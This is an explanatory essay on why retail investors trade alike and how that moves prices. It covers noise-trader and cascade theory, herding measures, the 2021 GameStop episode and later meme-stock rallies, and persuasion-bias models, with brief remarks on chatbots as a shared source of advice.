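# What finfluencer and online-forum trading episodes reveal about persuasive advice at scale

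## Why does it matter whether small investors make the same trade at the same time?

Since about 2018, internet forums, social-media personalities and trading apps have sometimes led many small investors into the same trades. The best-known case is GameStop, an American video-game retailer whose share price soared in January 2021 while users of an online forum urged one another to buy. People now also ask AI systems about investing, so one program may advise a great many savers at once. Whether that matters for markets depends on what happens to prices when small investors stop acting independently, which is an older question in finance.

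A retail investor is a private person who invests their own money, usually in small amounts. Pension funds, insurers and other professional holders are institutional investors. A finfluencer is a person who gives investment views or tips to a following on social media. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. Someone who asks a chatbot which shares to buy gets a private answer, written for them on the spot.

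Retail investors as a group can buy far more than they sell, or sell far more than they buy. *A record week for retail buying* (Kawa, 2026), an article for a news outlet owned by the US trading app Robinhood, reports that Robinhood's customers made their largest five-day net purchases of individual shares ever in late September 2026. They bought especially heavily on two days when the market was falling, and they bought a lot of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac on the day of its biggest-ever drop. Researchers measure this kind of one-sided trading with the order imbalance, which is a group's purchases minus its sales, as a share of its total trading. A group that buys $60 million of a share and sells $40 million has an order imbalance of 20 percent. Somebody outside the group must have sold it the extra $20 million of shares, and the price may have had to rise to persuade them.

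### When mistakes cancel

Suppose 10,000 retail investors each buy or sell one share of the same company today, and none of them knows anything useful about it. If they decide independently, roughly half will buy and half will sell, with a gap between the two sides of typically about 100 shares, or 1 percent of their trading. Because they mostly trade with each other, their orders should barely move the price, however foolish each decision was.

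That changes quickly once the decisions have something in common. Write n for the number of investors, s² for the variance of one investor's trade (how widely it scatters around its average) and r for the correlation between any two investors' trades, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total has n terms of size s², one for each investor, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives

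variance of the average trade = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r].

The part that comes from individual quirks shrinks as the crowd grows. The part that comes from r does not. A handy way to express this is the effective number of investors, the number of independent investors whose average trade would vary just as much:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With 10,000 investors and r = 0.05, the denominator is about 501 and the effective number is about 20. The typical surplus on one side is about 2,200 shares, 22 times what it would be if the investors traded independently. Adding investors barely raises the effective number, because it can never exceed 1/r. A million investors with the same correlation would still have an effective number of about 20.

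A correlation of 0.05 would be very hard to notice by watching individual investors. If buying and selling are equally likely, any two investors would make the same choice 52.5 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected by chance. If each person's trade is the sum of a shared influence and a private one, the shared influence accounts for 5 percent of the variance and the private one for 95 percent. A source of advice can therefore have a large effect on the total even if most of its audience mostly ignores it. The formula assumes that all trades are the same size and all pairs of investors are equally correlated, which isn't true of real crowds.

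### Why professionals do not always correct the price

Small investors making the same trade at the same time need not distort prices if others are willing to take the other side. The economists Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama argued that professionals will do so, selling when uninformed investors push a share above what the company is worth and buying when they push it below. In their account, the professionals profit, while the uninformed lose money and eventually drop out of the market.

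De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) gave the standard reply in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*. They point out that betting against "noise traders", investors who mistake noise for information, is risky even for someone who knows exactly what the share is worth, because the noise traders' views may become more extreme before they correct them.

The danger is clearest in short selling, the usual way to bet on a fall. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. Suppose a share is worth $10 but enthusiastic buyers have pushed its price to $20. A professional who sells it short makes $10 if the price falls back to $10. But if the price rises to $60 and the professional has to buy the share back then, the loss is $40, even if the share is still worth only $10. A cautious professional who answers to clients will therefore bet less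 than the mispricing alone would seem to justify, or stay out.

De Long and colleagues turned this into a model with two assets that pay exactly the same fixed dividend. One always costs 1. The other exists in limited supply, and a fraction μ of investors misjudge its future price by an amount m, which changes unpredictably from period to period around an average m̄ with variance σ². With i for the rate of interest and γ for investors' aversion to risk, the price of the second asset comes out as

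P = 1 + μ(m − m̄)/(1 + i) + μm̄/i − 2γμ²σ²/[i(1 + i)²].

The first term, 1, is the true value. The second term is the effect of the noise traders' current mood. If they are a fifth of the market, the interest rate is 5 percent, and they overestimate next period's price by 0.10 more than usual, the price rises by about 1.9 percent even though nothing about the dividend has changed. The third term is the effect of their average optimism. The last term is a discount that everyone demands for the risk that the mood will change, and it exists only because the mood is unpredictable.

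All the noise traders in this model make the same mistake at the same time. If their mistakes were instead independent and averaged zero, they would cancel out in a large crowd and the price would go back to 1. The arithmetic of the effective number and the theory of mispricing therefore both depend on the shared part of the mistakes, which is the part professionals fear.

Noise traders who are too optimistic on average hold more of the risky asset than the professionals do. The risk they create has pushed down its price, so they can earn higher average returns than the professionals. In that case, the process Friedman described does not eliminate them.

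It is less clear how far this applies to a single share, because De Long and colleagues say the risk in their model has to be marketwide. If investors made unrelated mistakes about many small companies, professionals could spread their bets over all of them and correct every price at little risk. A craze for one company looks more like that case, so there must be another reason why professionals don't correct the price. One possible explanation is that big institutions don't respond much to prices. Van der Beck and Jaunin (2021), in *The Equity Market Implications of the Retail Investment Boom*, estimated how strongly institutions and Robinhood users each adjust their holdings when prices change. Robinhood users owned a negligible share of the market's wealth, yet in the second quarter of 2020 they accounted for more than 7 percent of the differences in return between shares, because institutional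 demand was so unresponsive. That estimate comes from a structural model and depends on the model's description of demand being roughly right.

Older evidence comes from closed-end funds, which hold a portfolio of securities and have a fixed number of shares that trade on an exchange. Anyone can calculate what the portfolio is worth, so a gap between that value and the price of the fund's shares is hard to explain as a disagreement about fundamentals. The shares usually trade at a discount to the portfolio's value, and *Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle* (Lee, Shleifer and Thaler, 1991) used that discount as a measure of small investors' mood. Individuals are the main holders of both closed-end funds and small companies' shares, and the discounts narrowed when small companies' shares did well. A common mood among retail investors would produce that pattern, but the evidence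 is indirect because prices moving together do not show who was trading.

### Copying, common sources and coordination

Correlated trading means only that many investors buy or sell the same things at the same time. It can result from copying, a common source, or deliberate coordination, which work differently enough to be worth distinguishing.

The word herding is best reserved for copying, where investors follow others and set aside what they know themselves. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how rational people can end up doing this. Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as an investment, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, and each sees what earlier people did but not why.

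The first person follows her hint. The second can infer her hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he does the same; if it disagrees, the evidence is tied and he tosses a coin. Suppose both buy. The third person will then buy even if her hint is negative, because the first buyer must have had a positive hint and the second probably did too, and together these outweigh hers. Others therefore can't infer her hint from her purchase, so the fourth person is in the same position and also buys, as does everyone after. This is an informational cascade, in which people's actions no longer depend on their private information.

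With hints of this quality, the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues imply that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong choice about 25 percent of the time. One person acting alone on a hint is wrong 30 percent of the time, so thousands of imitators do little better than one individual. If just eleven people pooled their hints and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 8 percent of the time. Cascades also start quickly, and even when hints are barely better than coin tosses, the chance that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1 percent. They break easily too, because everyone can see that they rest on little information, and one credible public announcement may be enough to reverse them.

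In the basic model the cost of joining stays the same, but in a stock market the price of a share rises as people buy it, which makes copying the earlier buyers less attractive. Romano notes in *Informational cascades in financial economics* that one might expect prices to remove the temptation to copy altogether, though later theoretical work has found mechanisms by which cascades can arise in financial markets too. Cascades are therefore a possible cause of crowded trades, but one has to show in each case that they were the actual cause.

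Investors can make the same trade without watching each other if they share a source of advice. Thousands of people read the same newsletter, follow the same finfluencer or ask the same chatbot similar questions, and each acts on the advice. Any error in it affects all of them. In the formula, the source supplies the shared part of everyone's trade, and r measures how much that part counts. The correlation lasts as long as the source keeps giving the same advice and people keep taking it. A cascade might end when a few people change their minds, but this correlation would not, because nobody was following those few.

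Small investors who make the same trade at the same time don't necessarily do harm. The trouble begins when they share a mistake, but if they are all reacting to accurate news about a company, they bring the price to its proper level sooner. In *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) make this point about professional money managers, who read much the same reports and may all respond to the same signals.

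Deliberate coordination is harder to achieve. Some actions become more rewarding as more people take them. In *What drives the herding behavior of individual investors?*, Merli and Roger (2011) list this among the rational reasons for herding. They give the example of investors who trade at the same time because shares are then easier to buy and sell. An attempt to drive up a price is a more dramatic example. Suppose it succeeds only if 1,000 people buy, and anyone who buys in a smaller group loses money.

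Now suppose that 1,000 people each receive a private letter describing the plan. Buying is a gamble for each of them, because none can tell whether the others have heard. Adding a line to every letter saying that 999 others were sent one doesn't quite solve the problem, because some letters get lost. I may be sure that yours arrived but not that you are sure mine did. If you aren't, you may not buy, and then I shouldn't either. The group needs common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the plan, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know, and so on. A public post with thousands of visible replies provides this, because readers see the post and also see each other reading it.

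A finfluencer's public video can therefore be a common source and also create common knowledge. A chatbot can be a common source too, but its chats are private, so they don't create common knowledge. If a million users received the same tip on the same afternoon, none of them would learn from the chat that the others had it, though they could find out by comparing answers in public.

### How researchers measure correlated trading

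Over the whole market there is nothing to measure, since every purchase is somebody's sale. Correlated trading can show up only within a group, such as the customers of one broker. The most widely used yardstick comes from Lakonishok and colleagues, who built it for pension funds. For one share in one period it is

H = |B/(B + S) − p| − AF.

B is the number of investors in the group who bought on balance, and S is the number who sold. p is the buyers' share across all stocks in that period, and subtracting it keeps a general move into the stock market from looking like a rush into one company. Independent decisions rarely match p exactly, so AF adjusts for chance. It is the average gap between the buyers' share of the group and p that such decisions would produce. When p is one half, AF is about 0.12 for ten investors and 0.04 for a hundred. A 70–30 split therefore gives an H of about 0.08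 among ten investors and 0.16 among a hundred, because chance is much less likely to produce that split in the larger group.

Lakonishok and colleagues applied this to 769 American pension funds under 341 managers from 1985 to 1989 and found an average H of only 2.7 percent per quarter. The median was 0.1 percent. Managers were somewhat more alike in the shares of the smallest companies, at 6.1 percent, but those made up a tiny part of their trading. (They call all of this herding. What H picks up is correlated trading, whatever its cause.)

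Retail investors trade much more alike. *Correlated Trading and Returns* (Dorn, Huberman and Sengmueller, 2008) uses the complete records of more than 37,000 clients of a German discount broker between February 1998 and May 2000. In a typical stock and quarter, 57 percent of those trading were on the same side, and the average H was 8.3 percent. The broker promoted new share issues on its website but gave no investment advice, so its recommendations could not explain the similarity in other trades. Limit orders, which are instructions to trade only at a certain price or better, explained only a fraction of the similarity, which arises because a single price jump can trigger many of them at once. Trades that looked like bets on the price were more alike than trades that looked like routine saving or withdrawal.

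Merli and Roger studied 87,373 clients of a large broker in France from 1999 to 2006 and found an average H of 12.6 percent per month, compared with 6.4 percent for the Germans. In *Systematic noise*, Barber, Odean and Zhu (2009) report highly correlated and persistent trading among 66,465 households at one American broker and 665,533 investors at another. They suspect the cause is shared psychological habits, such as buying what has recently risen and holding on to losing shares. Shared habits can therefore lead many investors to make the same trades without a common adviser.

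These numbers give a rough estimate of the effective number of investors. If many people trade each share and the proportion of buyers follows a bell curve centred on one half, the correlation r is about 2πH². The German figure of 8.3 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.043, which means that the proportion of buyers in any one share and quarter varied as much as it would among at most 23 people deciding independently. The French figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.10 and at most 10 independent people in a month. The worked case of r = 0.05 was therefore quite ordinary among retail investors before smartphones, meme stocks or chatbots.

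To find out whether such trading moves prices, researchers compare it with abnormal returns. An abnormal return is a share's return minus what its exposure to general market risks would predict. If a share gains 10 percent in a month when its exposure to those risks predicts 7, its abnormal return is 3 percent. Lakonishok and colleagues used a simple version, subtracting the return on companies of similar size, and found that the shares pension funds bought on balance beat that benchmark by 1.8 percent in the same quarter. Quarterly data don't show whether the buying or the rise came first. Dorn and colleagues had daily records, which allowed a closer look. On a given day, the third of shares that the clients they studied bought most aggressively in speculative trades beat the third they sold most heavily by 1.7 percent, in raw returns, and continued to do better afterwards. They think persistent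 buying pressure is the likely reason. Such pressure should eventually fade and the price fall back, which is one way to tell it from foresight.

The measure has weaknesses that affect every result based on it. It counts traders and ignores how much each one trades. Merli and Roger also explain that it comes out too low when herding is present, especially when few people trade the share. With a corrected version they get 21.8 percent for their French sample, and the true value lies between the original and corrected figures. Because of the term p, the measure also misses a rush into shares in general. Most importantly, H cannot distinguish investors copying each other from investors responding to a common source, since 70 buyers and 30 sellers produce the same value in both cases. Separating the causes requires an event that affects only one of them, such as a trading app unexpectedly going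 down for an hour.

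## How did forum users move the price of GameStop and later meme stocks?

In January 2021, forum posts, news coverage, short sellers and trading apps all affected GameStop's price within about two weeks, so its rise was not a clean test of that kind. But it is unusually well documented. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, reviewed the trading data, a committee of Congress questioned the main participants, and researchers collected more than a million forum posts. GameStop became the standard example of a meme stock, a share whose price and trading volume surge because of attention and enthusiasm online.

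### From 529 subscribers to 900,000 accounts

Keith Gill, who developed financial education classes for an insurance company, first bought call options on GameStop in June 2019. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. It costs much less than the share and can multiply in value if the share price rises far enough, but otherwise it expires worthless, as many of Gill's did. In *Testimony of Keith Patrick Gill* (2021), given to Congress, he said that investors were exaggerating the risk of bankruptcy. GameStop's loyalty scheme had over 60 million members, new game consoles were due in late 2020, and he thought the company could rebuild itself around online sales. He shared this analysis on YouTube and on r/wallstreetbets, a forum for high-risk trades on the website Reddit. His last YouTube stream of 2020 peaked at only 96 viewers, and on Christmas morning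 he had 529 subscribers.

Other forum users were more interested in how many people were betting against the company. Harty (2021) reports in *GameStop report from SEC sheds new light on meme stock mania*, an account of the SEC staff's findings, that the shares short sellers had borrowed and sold amounted to around 100 percent of all GameStop shares throughout 2020. The total can get that high because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. One of the short sellers was the hedge fund Melvin Capital, a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy clients. Its founder said in *Testimony of Gabriel Plotkin* (2021) that Melvin had bet against GameStop since the fund opened six years earlier, because downloads were replacing games sold in shops.

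In October 2020, a forum user posted a video explaining how Melvin's position could set off a short squeeze (Lucchini, Aiello and colleagues, *From Reddit to Wall Street*, 2021). In a short squeeze, losses from a rising price force short sellers to buy the shares back, which pushes the price up further.

The price rose sharply after GameStop announced a new board on 11 January 2021 that included Ryan Cohen, a founder of the online pet shop Chewy. The share gained 57 percent between the opening of trading on 13 January and the opening on 14 January. On 19 January Citron Research, a website run by a well-known short seller, predicted that the price would fall and called the buyers "suckers at this poker game". A week later Elon Musk tweeted "Gamestonk!!" with a link to the forum. The price rose from a low of about $17 on 8 January to $483 on 28 January, a gain of some 2,700 percent.

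The number of accounts trading GameStop each day rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of January to almost 900,000 on the 27th. Trading averaged 100 million shares a day between 13 and 29 January, a 14-fold increase on the year before, according to SEC staff figures reported by Above the Law (2021).

Some of these people were betting against GameStop. *Who participated in the GameStop frenzy* (Hasso, Müller and colleagues, 2021) analysed 65 million trades by more than 700,000 customers of one broker. On 27 January, when their GameStop trades were most one-sided, 67 percent were bets on a rise and the rest were bets on a fall. Splits like that are not rare among retail investors even in quiet times, but more people were now trading. A 67–33 split among 10,000 investors leaves 3,400 more buyers than sellers, while the same split among 900,000 leaves 306,000.

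### Was it really a squeeze?

In October 2021 the SEC staff published a report that tested the popular explanations for GameStop's rise. They found that short sellers bought shares back in bursts, which probably raised the price at times, but that these purchases were only a small part of all buying. Al Jazeera's *SEC GameStop report ends conspiracies around its volatility* (2021) notes that the price also stayed high after the direct effects of such purchases should have faded. The staff concluded that "it was the positive sentiment, not the buying-to-cover, that sustained" the rise over several weeks. They couldn't determine why people were buying, but suggested that some may have wanted to keep a squeeze going.

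Plotkin's testimony fits this account. He said Melvin closed its position days before 28 January, when brokers restricted trading and the price peaked. Purchases by Melvin, the best-known victim, therefore can't explain the last part of the climb, though other short sellers may have held out longer.

Allen, Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Squeezing Shorts Through Social Media Platforms*, nevertheless call the events in GameStop and several similar shares short squeezes and attribute them to retail investors coordinating on social media. In an early draft with the same title, Nowak, Pirovano and colleagues (2021) also say that automated accounts played no part. The journal version gives a central role to options and to constraints on borrowing shares.

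The SEC staff's account and the competing one agree that retail buying drove the price and that short sellers covered at a loss, but they differ on how much the covering added. Covering's share of trading volume is an imperfect measure of its effect, because someone who has to buy will pay almost any price, so a little forced buying can move the price a lot. But forced buying doesn't explain why the price stayed high afterwards. The prospect of a squeeze probably did more than the squeeze itself, because it gave people a reason to buy and then to hold.

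Forum users also attributed the price rise to a "gamma squeeze". Market-makers are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. A market-maker that sells a call option loses money if the share price rises, so it buys some shares as a hedge. The more likely the option is to pay off, the more shares it needs. For example, a market-maker that has sold a call on 100 shares might hold 30 of them, then buy another 30 if the price rises. Across many thousands of options, these purchases could push the price up further and require still more purchases.

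Retail trading in GameStop options rose from $58.5 million on 21 January to $2.4 billion on 27 January. But the SEC staff found that most of the increase came from put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, so they pay off when a share falls. Michelle Price reported for Reuters that the staff also found market-makers were buying calls rather than selling them. A market-maker that has bought calls hedges by selling shares, and it sells more as the price rises, which would have slowed the rally. The staff therefore saw no evidence of a gamma squeeze. Options could still have mattered in the way Allen and colleagues suggest, if only because a call lets someone with a few hundred dollars bet on a hundred shares.

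### Why the brokers stopped the buying

On 28 January Robinhood let its customers sell GameStop but not buy it, and several other brokers also imposed limits. The SEC staff traced the restrictions to the clearing house, which guarantees that buyers get their shares and sellers get their money. Many customers had instead suspected a plot to rescue the hedge funds.

In 2021 trades took two days to settle, and a broker might go bankrupt in between. Fortune (2021) explained that the clearing house therefore wanted larger cash deposits from brokers such as Robinhood, in case the price collapsed before the trades settled. The clearing house offsets a broker's purchases of a share against its sales. When customers are evenly split between buying and selling, most of their trades cancel out and the deposit is modest, but it can become very large when nearly all of them are buying the same volatile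 share.

At about 5:11 that morning, Robinhood received an automated notice that it needed $3.7 billion on deposit, according to staff of the House Financial Services Committee. It had about $700 million and had until 10 a.m. to find the other $3 billion. One Robinhood executive texted another, "Huge liquidity issue." About $1.3 billion of the requirement covered the risk of price moves, mostly in the cinema chain AMC, another meme stock. Another $2.2 billion was a surcharge that Robinhood had left out of its planning. Bodson (2021), the clearing house's chief executive, told Congress that the surcharge is meant to discourage brokers from taking on more risk than their capital can support.

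The clearing house waived $9.7 billion of deposits across all brokers that day. By 9:11 a.m. Robinhood's requirement had fallen to $1.4 billion, which, according to Quartz, still left it $700 million short. Robinhood stopped the purchases. Its chief executive, Tenev (2021), told Congress that this was necessary to meet the deposit requirements, and that the company had since raised $3.4 billion.

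During that day's trading GameStop fell from $483 to as low as $112, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Robinhood raises $1 billion to counter cash crunch* (2021). It closed at $193.60, down 44 percent. The value of the GameStop shares held by Robinhood's customers fell from a peak of $2.6 billion to $1.2 billion the next day. The committee's staff say the restrictions and some brokers' technical outages pushed prices down. Blocking purchases while allowing sales would have that effect, but nobody can tell from the timing how far the price would have fallen anyway. The price was down to $52.40 by 12 February, but a year later Axios (2022) put it at about 450 percent above its level before the frenzy.

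### Holding pays only if others hold

A squeeze is a coordination problem. Suppose 1,000 forum users each own one share of a company that is worth $10 a share. The price is now $50, and short sellers will eventually have to buy back 400 shares. If nearly everyone holds, the price will go to $200. If many people sell, it will drop to $10. Selling now brings $50 for certain. If q is the probability that the others hold, the expected value of holding is

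200q + 10(1 − q),

which is more than 50 when q is above about 21 percent. Anyone who thinks the others will probably hold should therefore hold too, and anyone who expects them to sell should get out first. Either belief makes itself true if enough people share it.

The problem changes once the price reaches $200. The short sellers need only 400 shares, so if all 1,000 owners try to sell and no new buyers turn up, 400 of them get $200 and 600 are left with shares worth $10. Each owner therefore wants to sell just before the others. Hasso and colleagues compare holding to a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The comparison fits the peak well, but while the price is still rising, the main difficulty is trust.

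The forum's rules made it easier for users to trust each other. Users could label a post "YOLO" ("you only live once") only if they had at least $10,000 at risk in options or $25,000 in shares, and moderators required a screenshot as proof. Posts labelled as gains or losses also needed screenshots, and people who misused the labels risked a permanent ban. A user who showed a large loss and hadn't sold looked like someone who would hold, though they could still sell right after posting. Thousands of others could see and comment on the same screenshot, so it also helped to create common knowledge.

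Lucchini and colleagues used these posts to measure commitment. They used the labels and an image classifier trained to recognise brokerage screenshots to identify 36,128 GameStop posts with proof of a stake, by 30,133 users, between 27 November 2020 and 3 February 2021. Users made a few dozen such posts a day before the new board was announced. The daily number jumped tenfold on the day of the first price spike in mid-January and kept growing over the next eleven days, though the price did not grow comparably until 25 January.

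Lucchini and colleagues also mapped who replied to whom. Until 19 January, posts with proof of a stake came from the densely connected core of the discussion more often than if the same posts had been scattered across the network at random. Afterwards they spread towards the edge. The researchers conclude that a small committed minority set off the rise, and that its success drew in everyone else.

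The order of events supports this for the main surge in late January, but less so for the first spike, when posts jumped on the same day as the price and may have been a reaction to it. Group feeling seems to have come later still. Lucchini and colleagues measured it by how often people wrote "we" rather than "I". It peaked after Citron's attack and again when the price rose fastest, so they doubt that it started the movement.

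None of this required a leader. Gill testified that he did not belong to any group trying to move the price. Antonio Desiderio, the lead author of a later study, nonetheless says in *Researchers show Reddit users caused the famous GameStop 'short squeeze'* (2024) that there is enough evidence that the community "coordinated a collective financial strategy". These studies all rest on a single episode, and their forum data are incomplete. *Self-induced consensus of Reddit users to characterise the GameStop short squeeze* (2021) mentions that some of the planning took place on other platforms, such as the chat service Discord.

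### Who made money and who lost it

Melvin lost 53 percent of its investments in January, more than $4 billion. Al Jazeera reports that it took $2 billion from the investment firm Citadel and about $750 million from another, Point72. Plotkin rejects the word "bailout" and says Citadel saw a chance to buy cheaply. But the SEC staff found that hedge funds in general were not significantly affected. Gill was already telling his family that they were millionaires in December, before the frenzy began, when the share was at $20.

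The best evidence on how ordinary participants fared is the brokerage data of Hasso and colleagues. The table shows percentage returns on GameStop positions after trading costs, broken down by when people bought. Positions still open on 12 February 2021 are valued at that day's price.

| Group | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 11–12 January | −7.4 | +1.5 | +44.0 |
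| Bought 13–17 January | −21.5 | +1.8 | +50.3 |
| Bought 18–24 January | −12.3 | +3.9 | +128.0 |
| Bought from 25 January | −82.6 | −12.9 | +10.9 |
| Retail short sellers | −50.7 | −1.1 | +16.1 |

Most early buyers sold long before the peak, so the typical one gained very little from a share that later rose more than tenfold. The typical late buyer lost money, and a tenth of late buyers lost more than four-fifths of what they put in. Late buyers were also the largest group, since almost 96 percent of the broker's GameStop trades came in late January and early February.

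Later buyers had different trading histories from early ones, as well as different returns. Of those who bought on 11 or 12 January, 72 percent had previously bought highly volatile shares. Among those who bought from 25 January on, 23 percent had, not far above the 14 percent among customers who stayed out. Experienced gamblers bought first, and people with more ordinary trading habits followed once the story was in the news. Hasso and colleagues take the early buyers' history and readiness to sell as evidence that the episode was not mainly a protest against Wall Street. Some retail investors had bet that the price would fall. These data come from one broker, though, whose customers may not resemble those of others, and r/wallstreetbets regulars may have used different brokers.

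If short covering was a small part of the buying, most people who sold near the top must have sold to other enthusiasts or to professionals who had joined in, not to trapped hedge funds. Much of the money therefore moved from late buyers to earlier ones. Many stakes were small. In a Yahoo Finance–Harris poll described in Demo Memo's *The Demographics of the Viral Stock Frenzy* (2021), 53 percent of those who bought a "viral" share that January said they had invested $250 or less. In the same poll, 28 percent of Americans said they had bought one, and a third of those buyers said they had bought GameStop. That would be over 20 million people, which is hard to reconcile with 900,000 accounts on 27 January, so the poll is at best a rough guide.

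Other investors also faced higher trading costs. Hasso and colleagues report that the gap between GameStop's buying and selling prices at any moment averaged 1 cent in 2020 and 129 cents between 11 January and 1 February 2021. The higher share price accounts for part of that increase. Allen and colleagues found that trading conditions also deteriorated significantly for shares in the squeezed companies' competitors.

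### Later meme stocks

Gill returned to social media in May 2024 after about three years of silence. GameStop rose about 74 percent on 13 May and another 60 percent the next day, then lost most of the gain by the end of that week. It jumped again in early June, when Gill posted a screenshot of a very large position. GameStop used the two rallies to sell about $3 billion of new shares, which left enthusiasts with more shares to absorb. tastylive, a broker's media arm, described a broad rally in which short sellers were buying shares back, without a gamma squeeze. It thought there had been a gamma squeeze in 2021, contrary to the SEC staff's findings.

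In July 2025 enthusiasm for meme stocks spread to several companies within days. Shares of Opendoor, which buys and sells homes online, cost about 50 cents in late June. After a hedge fund manager promoted the stock on the social network X, the price briefly neared $5 on 21 July. It fell by more than half within two weeks, but passed $10 in September after the company appointed a new chief executive. Shares of the department store chain Kohl's roughly doubled at one point on 22 July and finished the day up about 38 percent.

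The clearest case of 2026 is the burger chain Wendy's. Ehsan (2026), in *Reddit Wants to 'Save Wendy's'*, traces the rally to a two-word Reddit post. The company's shares had fallen a long way, and short sellers had bet against 29 percent of them, compared with around 100 percent at GameStop. On 24 June the price rose 27 percent in early trading, according to Reuters' *Wendy's hits over seven-month high as retail traders spark meme-like rally* (2026). Chauhan (2026), in *Wendy's jumps 20% as retail traders spark meme-like rally*, reported that it was also the top trending share that morning on Stocktwits, a forum for retail investors. Scott (2026), in *Reddit's WallStreetBets Rallies To "Save Wendy's"*, put the surge at 42 percent, with record retail buying. The rally only returned the share to its price of about seven months earlier.

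Meme-stock rallies have kept coming, though none of them approached GameStop's rise of 2,700 percent in three weeks. They still seem to start with a public post and a company that many professionals are betting against. It isn't known whether chatbots played any part. A broker's records wouldn't show whether someone who saw the Wendy's post then asked a chatbot about the company.

Gill's influence on GameStop has shrunk. On 19 November 2026, he posted on X for the first time in nearly two years, sharing a picture of a video-game cat without any text. 吳 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *迷因股靈魂人物回歸發文 GameStop盤中聞訊上漲3%* that the share price rose 3 percent. The release of the long-awaited game Grand Theft Auto VI on the same day may have contributed to the rise.

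## How do forums spread a trading idea, and what happens to its quality?

Many people who bought GameStop shares in late January 2021 had probably never seen Keith Gill's analysis of the company. They heard about GameStop from other forum users, friends or the news, often several times a day. How an idea spreads affects who believes it, how firmly, and how much of the original reasoning reaches them.

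### Hearing one source three times

Suppose you think a share is worth $20, and three friends each tell you it is worth $40. If they worked this out separately, and all four estimates are equally reliable, your best estimate is the average, $35. But if all three got the number from the same forum post, you have heard only one other opinion, and your best estimate is $30.

Someone who settles on $35 anyway has counted one source three times. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. It also makes people overconfident. If each independent estimate is typically off by $10, a person who believes they have four of them will expect the average to be off by about $5. It will typically be off by about $7.90, because one stranger's guess makes up three-quarters of the average.

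The mistake is easy to make, since people seldom mention where an opinion came from and listeners lose track of who told them what. It compounds on a forum, where readers repeat the idea in their own posts and the original author may then take their agreement as confirmation. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a person's influence on the group's opinion then depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate.

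Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested this on 144 students in Barcelona. Each student received a private hint about an unknown number and then exchanged estimates with others in a group of four for sixteen rounds. The researchers paid for accuracy and showed everyone a diagram of who heard whom. When everyone heard two neighbours, the four hints ended up with roughly equal weight in the group's estimates, as they should. In other groups the links were uneven, with these results:

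| Student | Who heard them | Correct weight | Weight predicted by persuasion bias | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 25% | 38% | 36% |
| B | C | 25% | 7% | 7% |
| C | B and D | 25% | 19% | 22% |
| D | A and C | 25% | 36% | 34% |

C and D each had two listeners, but one of D's listeners was A, whom everyone heard. D's hint therefore had much more influence than C's, though it was no better.

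Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, used a different network and found that people also gained influence by listening to many others, which fits simple persuasion bias less neatly. This is a more sensible way to assign influence, because someone who hears more people knows more. Brandts and colleagues then tested the same network, and their results were again closer to simple persuasion bias. I am therefore fairly confident that people overcount well-connected sources, but less confident about the exact rule they use.

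### How repetition becomes a bubble

In *Game on*, Pedersen (2022) builds persuasion bias into a model of a stock market. Most investors in the model are naive. Each period they average the views of the people they follow, always with the same weights. Fanatics never change their minds. Rational investors listen to everyone once, work out the correct value and then keep that view, because they have nothing new to learn.

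In Pedersen's smallest example there are five equally wealthy investors. The correct value of the share is $400, which the rational investor knows, and a fanatic insists on $500. The other three are naive, and one of them is an influencer whom the other two follow. Each period the influencer puts 70 percent weight on their own previous view, 20 percent on the fanatic's and 10 percent on the rational investor's. The influencer's view x stops moving when

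x = 0.7x + 0.2 × 500 + 0.1 × 400,

which gives about $467. The two followers put 40 percent on their own previous view, 40 percent on the influencer's, and 10 percent each on the fanatic's and the rational investor's. They end up at about $461. If risk is left aside, the price is the average of all five views, about $458.

The fanatic owns a fifth of the money but has pulled the price 57.8 percent of the way from $400 to $500. Pedersen calls this percentage the fanatic's thought leadership, θ, and the long-run price is

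P = correct value + θ × (fanatic's value − correct value).

If the influencer shifts another 10 points of weight from the rational investor to the fanatic, the price rises by $15.60, compared with only $3.30 if one of the followers does the same. Pedersen treats Elon Musk's tweet linking to r/wallstreetbets as the more powerful kind of shift.

The formula also implies that a fanatic can push the price higher by exaggerating. Raising the claim from $500 to $600 lifts the price to about $516, because naive investors in the model never discount a source for being absurd. Real investors presumably do at some point. The fanatics' complete stubbornness also helps sustain the bubble. When Pedersen lets them give just 3 percent weight to the rational view in a larger example with 100 investors, the bubble slowly deflates without any news. Forum users' praise for "diamond hands", meaning a refusal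 to sell, encourages the kind of stubbornness that keeps a bubble going in the model.

Professionals in this market don't necessarily correct the price. Suppose there is a chance π each period that the true value comes out and the bubble bursts. A rational short-term trader who buys can then expect to gain

(1 − π) × (next rise if the bubble continues) − π × (current overpricing).

With π at 4 percent, a share that is overpriced by $50 and about to rise another $5 offers an expected gain of $2.80, so the trader buys. Once the share is overpriced by $90 and about to rise only $1, the expected loss is $2.64, so the trader sells short. Professionals in the model therefore help inflate a bubble before they bet against it.

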